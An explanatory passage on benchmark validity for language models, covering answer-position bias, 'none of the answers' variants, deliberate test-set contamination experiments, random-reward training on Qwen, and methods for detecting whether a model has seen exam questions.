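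A preference matters most when the model doesn't know the answer. If a model knows 95% of the answers for certain, reordering the options can affect only the other 5%. A preference is therefore easiest to see when the question is hidden. Ovcharov tested newer models this way, using 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Shown only the options, Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions and scored 29%. Guessing at random would be expected to score 25%, but always choosing A would also have scored 29%.

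To remove the effect of such habits, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaged the four scores. If a model ignores the content and chooses each position with a fixed probability, its four scores equal those probabilities, which add up to 100%, so the average is always 25%. A model that always chooses A, for instance, scores 100% once and 0% three times. Any average above 25% must come from the content of the options. Evaluators can use the same averaging with the question visible, so that no model scores higher than another just because the right answers are in positions it favors.

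Ovcharov also found that some models still tended to avoid the first option when the option letters were replaced with digits or Cyrillic letters, so an option's position can matter as well as its letter.

### Ten options instead of four

As in Aristo's eight-option test, part of any drop comes from the lower odds of guessing correctly. Going from four options to ten would lower the score of a model that can answer 70% of the questions without guessing, and guesses on the rest, by only 4.5 points. A larger drop suggests that the new options confused the model.

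MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing many of the new ones. The new options may have made the right answer easier to spot. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. By the guessing formula, it could identify the answer to about 19% of the MMLU questions and 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The two benchmarks do not contain exactly the same questions, so the new options may not be responsible for the whole increase. But a language model's wrong answers probably differ in style from an exam writer's right ones, and a model can learn to detect the difference.

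Extra answer options no longer hinder leading models much. In tests by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, GPT-5.5 scored 80% on MMLU-Pro with reasoning turned off, and lucky guesses could account for only about two percentage points of that score.

### "None of the other answers"

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The researchers replaced the right option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

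| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical reasoning is the same, so they take the drops as a sign of pattern matching.

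The reasoning is not quite the same, though, because a candidate who originally had only to find the best option must now be sure that every remaining option is wrong. This is easy for Amira's bottle, since the glass obviously did not melt, but harder when the remaining options are medical treatments and one of them is a reasonable second choice. A model may also answer as if one of the specific options were right, which most exam candidates would assume.

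People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Bedi and colleagues did not test people, but *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions, a loss of about a third. When Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU, the relative losses were similar, typically 30% to 50%. For example, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, but it shows that a drop of this size does not prove that a model cannot reason. In Bedi and colleagues' study, the two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost a smaller share of their marks than the students did.

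The drops are also poor evidence of memorization. If a model had memorized the text of the right answer, the absence of that text should make "none of the other answers" easier to choose. A better explanation is that models tend to choose the most plausible option on the list. The results by subject fit this. In Tam and colleagues' tests, the loss was 18% in college mathematics, where a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed, and 66% in business ethics, where it has to compare the options.

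Training can change the habit. After Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions of this kind, its score rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was right. But its score fell from 64% to 55% when "none of the above" was one of the wrong options, apparently because it had started to choose that option too often. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

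### Options without the question

Chandak and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on the options of other benchmarks, much as Aristo's developers had done with RoBERTa. Qwen3-4B reached 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question and 93% on GoldenSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. Other researchers had created GoldenSwag to remove such clues from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, on which the trained model scored 87%.

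These scores show that the options contain clues, but not that ordinary models rely on them. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before the extra training and 41% after it. Even a model that can use the clues when it sees only the options may ignore them when it can also read the question.

Ovcharov also tested current models, with no special training for the task, on the judges' exam with the questions hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38%. Ovcharov then showed Haiku each set of options in eight random orders and removed every question that it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 49%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 8 to 11 points above chance, and the other models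 were within about three points of it. Removing the questions that one model can guess therefore does not stop a stronger model from guessing many of the rest.

Exploiting the format doesn't explain all of this. Simple clues were nearly useless on the judges' exam, where choosing the longest option gives only 28%. One question asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". The Ukrainian civil code uses the phrase with "minor", so somebody who knows the code could choose correctly without reading the question. That takes legal knowledge, although less than the exam is supposed to require. The models could also have remembered the questions, which have been public since July 2024, but Ovcharov looked for signs of this and found none. No people took the exam with the questions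 hidden, so nobody knows how well a lawyer would do.

The problem depends heavily on how the options are written. On LEXam, another set of law questions, the same test gave scores no better than chance. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

### Answers without options

The surest way to stop a model from using the options is to remove them, but the answers are then harder to mark. A model might write that Amira's bottle cracked because "ice takes up more room than water", which is correct but shares few words with option C. In what Chandak and colleagues call *answer matching*, a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer.

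To test this method, Chandak and colleagues marked 800 responses from four models by hand, on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured agreement with Scott's *π*, which corrects for chance:

*π* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Recent models agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. On mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly, even a very small model reached 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems reached only 0.26 agreement with the exact marking. In most of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but could not produce the answer on its own.

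Without the answer options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best models in the study got 60%. Part of this drop is the loss of lucky guesses, since a model that knows 60% of the answers would score 70% if it guessed the rest from four options. The options also let models check their answers, even when the wording gives no clues. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often solved the problem first and tried again if their result was not listed. A pupil would do the same, and would also find the exam harder without the options. The drop therefore shows that multiple-choice scores overstate how often a model can produce the answer unaided, but it doesn't show that the model was using shortcuts.

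The change also altered the models' rankings. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models, including a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, moved down. These models are from 2025 or earlier, but the choice of format could also favour some current models over others.

Some questions don't work without their options. "Which of these is a mammal?" has thousands of right answers, and other questions depend on the options to show how precise the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people judged to be specific enough and to have a single answer. This removed more than half of the original questions and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. An exam converted this way covers less of the original subject matter, so its score can't directly replace the multiple-choice score.

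## Training models on test questions on purpose

When a model does badly on reworded questions or a new exam, researchers usually have to guess how often it saw the originals in training. Most developers don't publish their training data. Even when they do, a search can miss copies, and widely copied questions may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Easier programming problems were more likely to have near-copies in the data, so a model would do better on those problems even if the copies had taught it nothing.

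Researchers can avoid this problem by contaminating a model themselves. They insert test questions into the training data a chosen number of times and train a second model without them for comparison. This is the only design in which they know how many times the model saw the questions, and if they pick the questions at random, differences in difficulty can't explain the result. Each number of repetitions may require training a separate model from scratch, which is expensive, so most of these models are far smaller than the ones people use.

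### Up to 3,162 copies of MATH

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems and their worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The number of copies was 0, 1, 3, 10, 32 and so on up to 3,162. The copies replaced some of the web text, so all models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, 20 tokens per parameter.

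Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test questions scored hardly better than models that had seen none. Near 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's. The same 100 copies would be about one part in 100,000 of the 15 trillion training tokens reported for Meta's Llama 3 70B. The threshold near 100 copies in these small models therefore can't be applied to a commercial model.

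Smaller doses didn't change the scores, but they did lower the models' *cross-entropy*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. For each dose, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the results to estimate the floor, the lowest cross-entropy that any amount of computing power could reach. With no copies the floor was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% per token. With 316 copies it was 0.035, or about 97%. Almost all the contaminated models, including those that had seen a single copy, got below the floor for clean training. But that floor comes from extending a curve for five tiny models to infinite computing power, so it is a poor guide to what a large clean model could achieve.

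When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the gains disappeared. In the published results, no model solved more than two of the 5,000 altered problems, regardless of its size or how much test data it was trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised the text rather than learned mathematics.

That is right for these models, but the uncontaminated ones could solve almost nothing either. A model that can't do algebra has little chance of learning a method from a worked solution. A model that already solves half of MATH might learn a technique from the copies and use it on new problems, but this study can't show whether it would. Gulati and colleagues' Putnam experiment hints that it might, since training on the original problems also raised their model's score on the variations. However, most of those variations kept the original answer.

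### Randomness and long solutions

The scores above come from models that always chose the most probable next token, a setting called a *temperature* of 0. Higher temperatures make the choice more random, and at 1 the model picks each token with the probability it assigned to that token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At a temperature of 1, models that had seen 1,000 copies scored about one-fortieth of what they scored at 0, no better than uncontaminated models.

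Raising the temperature reduced accuracy most on long solutions, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. If a model gives each correct token a 99% chance, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. For the largest model trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

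A model can also become surer of the text as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token *t* usually follows *E* + *A*/*t*^*α*, so the chance of reproducing a solution of *T* tokens is roughly

*P*(*T*) = exp(−Σ(*E* + *A*/*t*^*α*)), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

If *E* is above zero, the model's chance of reciting a solution shrinks exponentially with the solution's length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite even a very long solution with a fixed chance of success. Between these cases, it can recite short solutions but eventually makes a mistake in longer ones.

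Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" because it removes the benefit of contamination. It would be a less reliable test of a capable model, because randomness also causes mistakes in solutions that a model works out for itself. These uncontaminated models solved too few problems to show how much accuracy would be lost this way.

### Multiple-choice questions and forgetting

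A model has to memorize much less to choose an option than to write out a solution. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and part of ARC, into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They divided the questions into groups, repeated each group a different number of times and left 10,000 questions out. Each model answered by choosing the option it gave the highest probability.

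| Model size | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

*Accuracy after training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The paper gives the third dose as both 32 and 36 copies.*

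Four copies of the test questions added 6 points to the smallest model's score and nearly 16 to the largest one's. Schaeffer's models had barely improved after ten copies. The multiple-choice format probably explains much of this difference, since a model needs only a slight preference for the right option to earn the mark.

Model size and the amount of training text have opposite effects on the gain from copies, and the table combines them because the larger models also trained on more text. When Bordt and colleagues gave every model the same 7 billion tokens, the gain from four copies rose from 5 points in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. When they kept the model small and added text, the gain shrank. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points after training on twice the standard 20 tokens per parameter, but made no detectable difference after training on 15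 times the standard amount. Many current models train on well over ten times the standard amount, so a few copies may matter less for them than the table suggests.

The gain shrinks because models forget. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies early in training and then continued with new text. After the models had trained on another five times the standard amount of text, the researchers could no longer find an accuracy difference, even for questions inserted 144 times. The forgetting depended on the text being new. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the effect remained.

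They also tested OLMo-7B, an older open model with nearly 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of each question raised its scores by 17 points on average. Completing 13% of its remaining training then removed 87% of that gain, though about two points remained on each of HellaSwag and PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

A common training setting called *weight decay* helps to explain this. At each step it multiplies every parameter by 1 − *γλ*, where *γ* is the learning rate and *λ* is the strength of the decay. If *γλ* is 0.00003, the direct contribution of one update shrinks to 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues use this calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data and OLMo-7B the first 40%. The estimates are rough, because the researchers had to assume Llama's decay setting and the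 calculation leaves out an early update's influence on later ones. In their small model, however, forgetting was faster than the calculation predicted.

Schaeffer and colleagues found similar dilution with MATH. Training on more fresh text made clean models better at predicting the test solutions but made heavily contaminated models worse. The harm began at 32 copies of the test set in the smallest model, but at one copy in a model nearly three times its size.

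Forgetting may still be incomplete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the multiple-choice experiment and still detected an effect of 144 copies after the same five rounds of fresh training. It also detected an effect for the smallest dose but not for the doses in between, which contamination doesn't easily explain. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. Schaeffer's design avoids this problem by training a separate model for each dose, which takes much more compute.

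Bordt and colleagues' results are least reassuring for famous exam questions. Copies of test questions had the strongest effect when they were spread evenly through training, even compared with copies near the end. A popular competition problem that appears on hundreds of websites will probably be spread through training in this way.

### Using planted questions to correct a score

Larger models can memorize a question that appears only once in their training text. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with test questions added. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding a single copy of the questions raised accuracy on three benchmarks. On other questions from the same benchmarks, the models trained with test questions did little or no better than those trained without them, and sometimes did worse.

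Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers use this design on their own models. A developer would plant some test questions in the training data at known, random doses and use them to learn how the model behaves on questions it has memorised. It could then estimate what the model would have scored on the whole test without contamination.

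One of their formulas gives each question the value

*c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *y*

Here *c* is the estimated chance that the question was in the model's training data, *q* is the estimated chance that a clean model would get it right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly when *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.3, the answer counts as 0.44 of a mark instead of a full mark.

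Discarding the suspicious questions would be simpler than estimating *q*, but if hard questions leak more often, the remaining ones will be easier than the full test and the corrected score will still be too high. Estimating *q* avoids this error if the estimates are good.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on a pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, using the clean model's score as the correct value. Corrected scores were usually closer to that value than uncorrected ones. Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate a simple memory detector, although the detectors did only slightly better than chance on questions with only one copy in the training data. Estimating *q* took far more data. The method also requires the developer's cooperation, because nobody else can plant questions in a company's training data.

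### Near-copies

Developers try to remove test questions before training, mainly by searching for shared strings of text. This misses rewritten questions. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training items that state the same task as a test question, state a broader task that includes it, or supply the insight needed to solve it. They found such items in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these items.

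The definition is broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard task for anyone learning to program, and a student who had written one before the exam would not be cheating. These figures show how much of MBPP a model can practise in advance, and only some of that practice is contamination in the usual sense.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-copies of half the questions in a benchmark, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It rose equally on the half with copies and the half without, so the model must have learned something about MuSR puzzles in general. Its score on another set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the gains extend to other questions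 on the benchmark but no further. However, random guessing would score about 24% on the detective puzzles, so those puzzles may have been too hard for an improvement to show.

The other benchmarks gave different results. Near-copies barely helped on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and one kind of copy lowered the score by more than eight points. On MBPP, the model's score on the questions without copies rose by 7 points, which could be sampling error. Its score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, also rose from 55% to 67%, so here the practice seems to have carried over.

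Another experiment used what Spiesberger and colleagues call a realistic dose, four near-copies of each question per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR questions that had no copies in the training data than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference came from a drop in the clean model's score during training. The dose is also less realistic than it sounds, because it comes from MBPP, whose exercises are common in any collection of code, whereas the search had found no near-copies of MuSR. With four copies each of 125 questions, near-copies made up 5% of the training examples.

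In the Hubble experiments, by contrast, training on paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help models answer the originals. The stage of training may explain the difference, since Hubble mixed a few paraphrases into a huge amount of pretraining text, while Spiesberger and colleagues made near-copies a substantial part of a short fine-tuning run. If it does, near-copies matter most in post-training, where developers use many worked problems and don't follow them with a long run of fresh text.

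### Contamination and post-training

A model that seems to have forgotten test questions after pretraining may still benefit from them later. Kocyigit (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models on mathematics and programming tests and then continued pretraining on clean text. After 25 billion tokens, their advantage over models not trained on the tests could be close to zero. Post-training on data that contained no test questions brought the advantage back.

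Post-training on example answers raised scores only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also raised them on similar tests that had not leaked, with larger gains on those tests in larger models. Kocyigit's contaminated models therefore seem to have learned something usable from the leaked questions, which Schaeffer's tiny models could not do. Early contamination may also be more harmful in a finished model than the forgetting Bordt and colleagues measured at the end of pretraining suggests.

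Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in some of Schaeffer's models. After fine-tuning on MATH's training problems, models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set predicted its solutions better, while those trained on more than 10 predicted them worse. Most of the heavily contaminated models still improved on problems with changed numbers, so they were learning, but they were losing the memorised text faster. The results may differ from Kocyigit's because these models still had the test set memorised when fine-tuning began, whereas Kocyigit's had already lost most of their advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a lower test score after fine-tuning can therefore be a good sign.

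### Rewards for random answers

In 2025, several research groups reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data included test problems. Because Alibaba has not published that data, they did not know how much test material it contained, so they first checked whether the models could complete test problems from fragments.

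| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of problems whose remaining text the model reproduced exactly after seeing the first 60%.*

MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH test problems. When given only 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench problems, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. A model that sees only part of a question can't work out the answer unless it guesses the rest or gets lucky, so this is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised many of the older problems. It also fits MathArena's results, where another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had by far the largest excess on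 the 2024 AIME.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on problems that Qwen could not have seen. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and another on 700 ten-step problems, and checked each on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and scored higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

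They conclude that random rewards helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500. The training method makes this plausible. It limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% of the old value in either direction. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and random rewards push it both ways. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it cannot reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. On balance, random rewards then make likely tokens even more likely, and the tokens in memorised answers are already very likely.

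But the same mechanism would strengthen any habit the model already has, including useful ones. Some of the gain on MATH-500 came from learning the answer format, since the untrained model did much better when the researchers left out the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Long sums with decimal answers are also very different from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Testing the randomly rewarded models on new competition problems would better separate memory from habit. Wu and colleagues have shown that Qwen's MATH-500 scores are contaminated and that meaningless rewards don't teach arithmetic, but their claim that contamination explains the whole effect is less certain.

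### Practice without leaked questions

A model can gain from practising a type of question even if no test question has leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 *base models*, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. From late 2023, developers increasingly included exercises and question-and-answer text in pretraining, or chose their data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers compared models from before and after November 2023 with the equation

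*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models start to beat chance, and *r* is the chance score. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which could easily be chance, because older models gained far more from the practice. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher, so the practice did not simply make all models equal.

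The rankings changed too. Before practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 models trained with similar computing power, while the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, none of the three families was clearly ahead. Much of the Pythia models' earlier difficulty was with the format, so their scores had understated what they knew.

Changing the question format gave similar evidence. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by measuring how probable the model finds each answer, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had almost no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. When they switched MMLU from listed options to answer probabilities, the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than one. Memory of particular questions can't easily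 explain these changes, since the questions stayed the same. GSM8K has no options to remove, so contamination may explain more of the gap there.

These results are consistent with continued AI progress after 2023, because the comparison holds computing power constant and developers kept using more of it. Newer models were also smaller for the same computing power, so they cost less to run. For example, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after equal practice.

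Giving models equal practice is generally hard because outsiders can't fine-tune many commercial models and the result depends on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that practicing on different sets of reasoning problems can give the same model substantially different scores, and that MMLU's practice questions focus on reading comprehension while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no practice set.

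### Cheating or learning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard practice as cheating, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the training, and other athletes took it up. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but people want it to answer questions, so practice in answering them is part of making it useful. Practice can also reveal knowledge that a model already has, as it apparently did for Pythia. The skill works on questions the model has never seen, unlike a memorised answer key.

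The argument for calling it cheating is that it makes scores misleading and comparisons unfair. Developers present MMLU as a test of knowledge. If a model gains 7 points by getting better at choosing among lettered options, and the gain nearly disappears when the letters are removed, readers would be wrong to conclude that its knowledge of history or medicine has improved by that much. A developer that didn't practise will look worse for no reason that matters to most users. Competitors then have to practise too, and scores rise across the industry with no matching rise in knowledge.

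A model does learn from practising on test questions, but its score then measures something narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. Someone who wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions should use the ordinary score, because the practised skill is the one they need. Someone choosing a base model to train further should prefer scores after equal practice, because a lead that a little fine-tuning can erase is not a good reason to choose a model. A developer who claims that a model knows history or medicine should also report results without the lettered options.

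## Looking for signs that a model has seen the exam

Researchers who contaminate a model on purpose know what it has seen, but outsiders testing a finished commercial model have to look for traces of the exam. Most of the checks below use only the original questions, so they take far less work than writing a matched test. They mainly provide evidence about whether the questions were in the training data. This is separate from whether the score depends on them, since a model may have seen a question it could have solved anyway.

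### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for the exam. The usual method cuts each question into *n-grams*, which are overlapping runs of *n* words. The first 8-gram of the question about the cracked bottle is "Amira fills a glass bottle to the brim", and the second starts at "fills". If enough of a question's n-grams appear in a training document, the developer flags the question as contaminated.

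OpenAI used a similar search for the exam results in its GPT-4 report (2023). It removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the pretraining data. It then scored each exam with and without the flagged questions and published the lower score. OpenAI did not search the post-training data, which it considered too small to be likely to contain any particular question. That reasoning is weaker now that post-training collections include so many old competition problems.

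A match shows that the text was in the training data, although a question that quotes a famous speech will match even if the question itself never leaked. Finding no match shows much less, because changing one word in every eight, or translating the question, removes every shared 8-gram. In Spiesberger and colleagues' search of Olmo 3's training data, standard filters missed nearly all the near-copies. A developer's statement that it removed test questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the matching rule and says whether the search covered post-training data.

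Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so some search the web for exam questions instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looked up 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. This shows how easy the questions are to find online, but not which of the pages found a given model trained on. The paper also estimates that contamination added 3 to 5 points to accuracy, but it calculates this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by 0.4, not by comparing scores.

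### The probability of the text

The GSM1k study looked for memory of GSM8k in the probability that models assigned to its questions. *Min-K%*, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses only the tokens that are hardest to predict. A model that has never seen Amira's question can easily predict "water" after "to the brim with", but not that she then "screws the cap on tightly". If even the unpredictable parts get a fairly high probability, the model may have seen them before. The score is

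Min-K% = average of log *p* over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. In a 50-token question with *k* = 20, the average covers 10 tokens. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the score is −6.9, and if each has a probability of 1 in 20, it is −3.0.

The tester can interpret either number only by comparing it with scores for similar text that the model can't have seen, because a question in stock exam phrasing gets a high score even if it is new. The tester also needs the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Even with good data, these numbers can be only weakly related to inflated exam scores, as they were in the GSM1k study.

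Contamination is harder to detect when a model has trained on rewritten copies of the questions. For *DVD*, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite problems from two benchmarks, Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA, by changing the names, setting, numbers or order of the story. They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on only the rewritten versions, and accuracy on the original benchmarks rose. They measured each detection method by its *AUC*, the chance that a contaminated question gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On the Qwen models, Min-K% had an AUC between 0.34 and 0.58.

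The paper proposes another detector, which samples 50 answers to each question. It measures how improbable the 20 least probable tokens in each answer are, and how much this varies between answers. The idea is that a contaminated model sometimes reproduces a memorized solution and sometimes generates a new one, so its answers vary more. This detector had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.77 and beat the other methods in 15 of the 16 tests on Qwen models. A detector with an AUC of 0.74 still ranks about one in four pairs of seen and unseen questions in the wrong order, so it is too unreliable for judging single questions.

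On SuperGPQA, a simple test of how probable the reference answers were got an AUC of 0.33 to 0.41 for every Qwen model, so the answers to contaminated questions tended to be less probable than the answers to clean ones. Training on a rewritten copy is unlikely to cause that. The two groups of questions probably differed to begin with, in which case the new detector's figures may partly reflect that difference too.

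### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that looks for memory of a whole benchmark file. If its creators put the questions in an arbitrary order, a model that never saw the file should find that order no more probable than any other. The test works as follows:

1. The tester joins the questions together in their published order and computes the probability the model gives to the whole text.
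2. The tester shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation, for example 99 times.
3. If the published order gets the highest probability of all 100, the tester concludes that the model trained on the file.

A model that had not seen the exam would produce this result by chance one time in 100, so the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance, without needing a second set of unseen questions for comparison. The other checks on the text itself lack this advantage.

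The guarantee holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary, and exam order often isn't. AIME problems run roughly from easy to hard, so a model could assign the published order a higher probability just because other competitions are arranged the same way. The test is better suited to a benchmark whose creators shuffled the questions before release. A positive result is then strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but it doesn't show that this raised the model's score. A negative result is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the questions, because it may have seen every one of them on separate web pages without learning their order.

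### Completing a question from its opening

Testers who can only prompt a model can give it the start of a question and ask for the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Long, exact continuations like the ones it produced are hard to explain unless the model memorized the questions, especially if it can't continue newer ones.

In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could complete partial exam questions. Their dataset has 3,466 illustrated questions from Korean civil service, technical and hiring exams and from olympiads. For each question longer than 150 tokens, they gave the models the image and the first 35% of the question. In a second run, they added the exam's name and year as a hint. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how closely each continuation matched the real one, from 0 to 100.

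GPT-5 Mini refused 95% to 100% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 79% to 100%, depending on the exam and the hint. Gemini 3 Flash usually tried, but its average rating was only 7 to 19. Lee and colleagues found no strong evidence of simple memorization, but they accept that the models may have seen the questions.

The refusals are almost no evidence of whether a model has seen an exam. A model may refuse because it doesn't know the text, or because its developer trained it not to reproduce documents or not to invent missing ones. The hint lowered Gemini 3 Pro's refusals on the technical exams from 94% to 79%, so some refusals reflected unwillingness to try. Most of the extra attempts were invented text, so there was little sign that the model had memorized those exams but refused to reproduce them.

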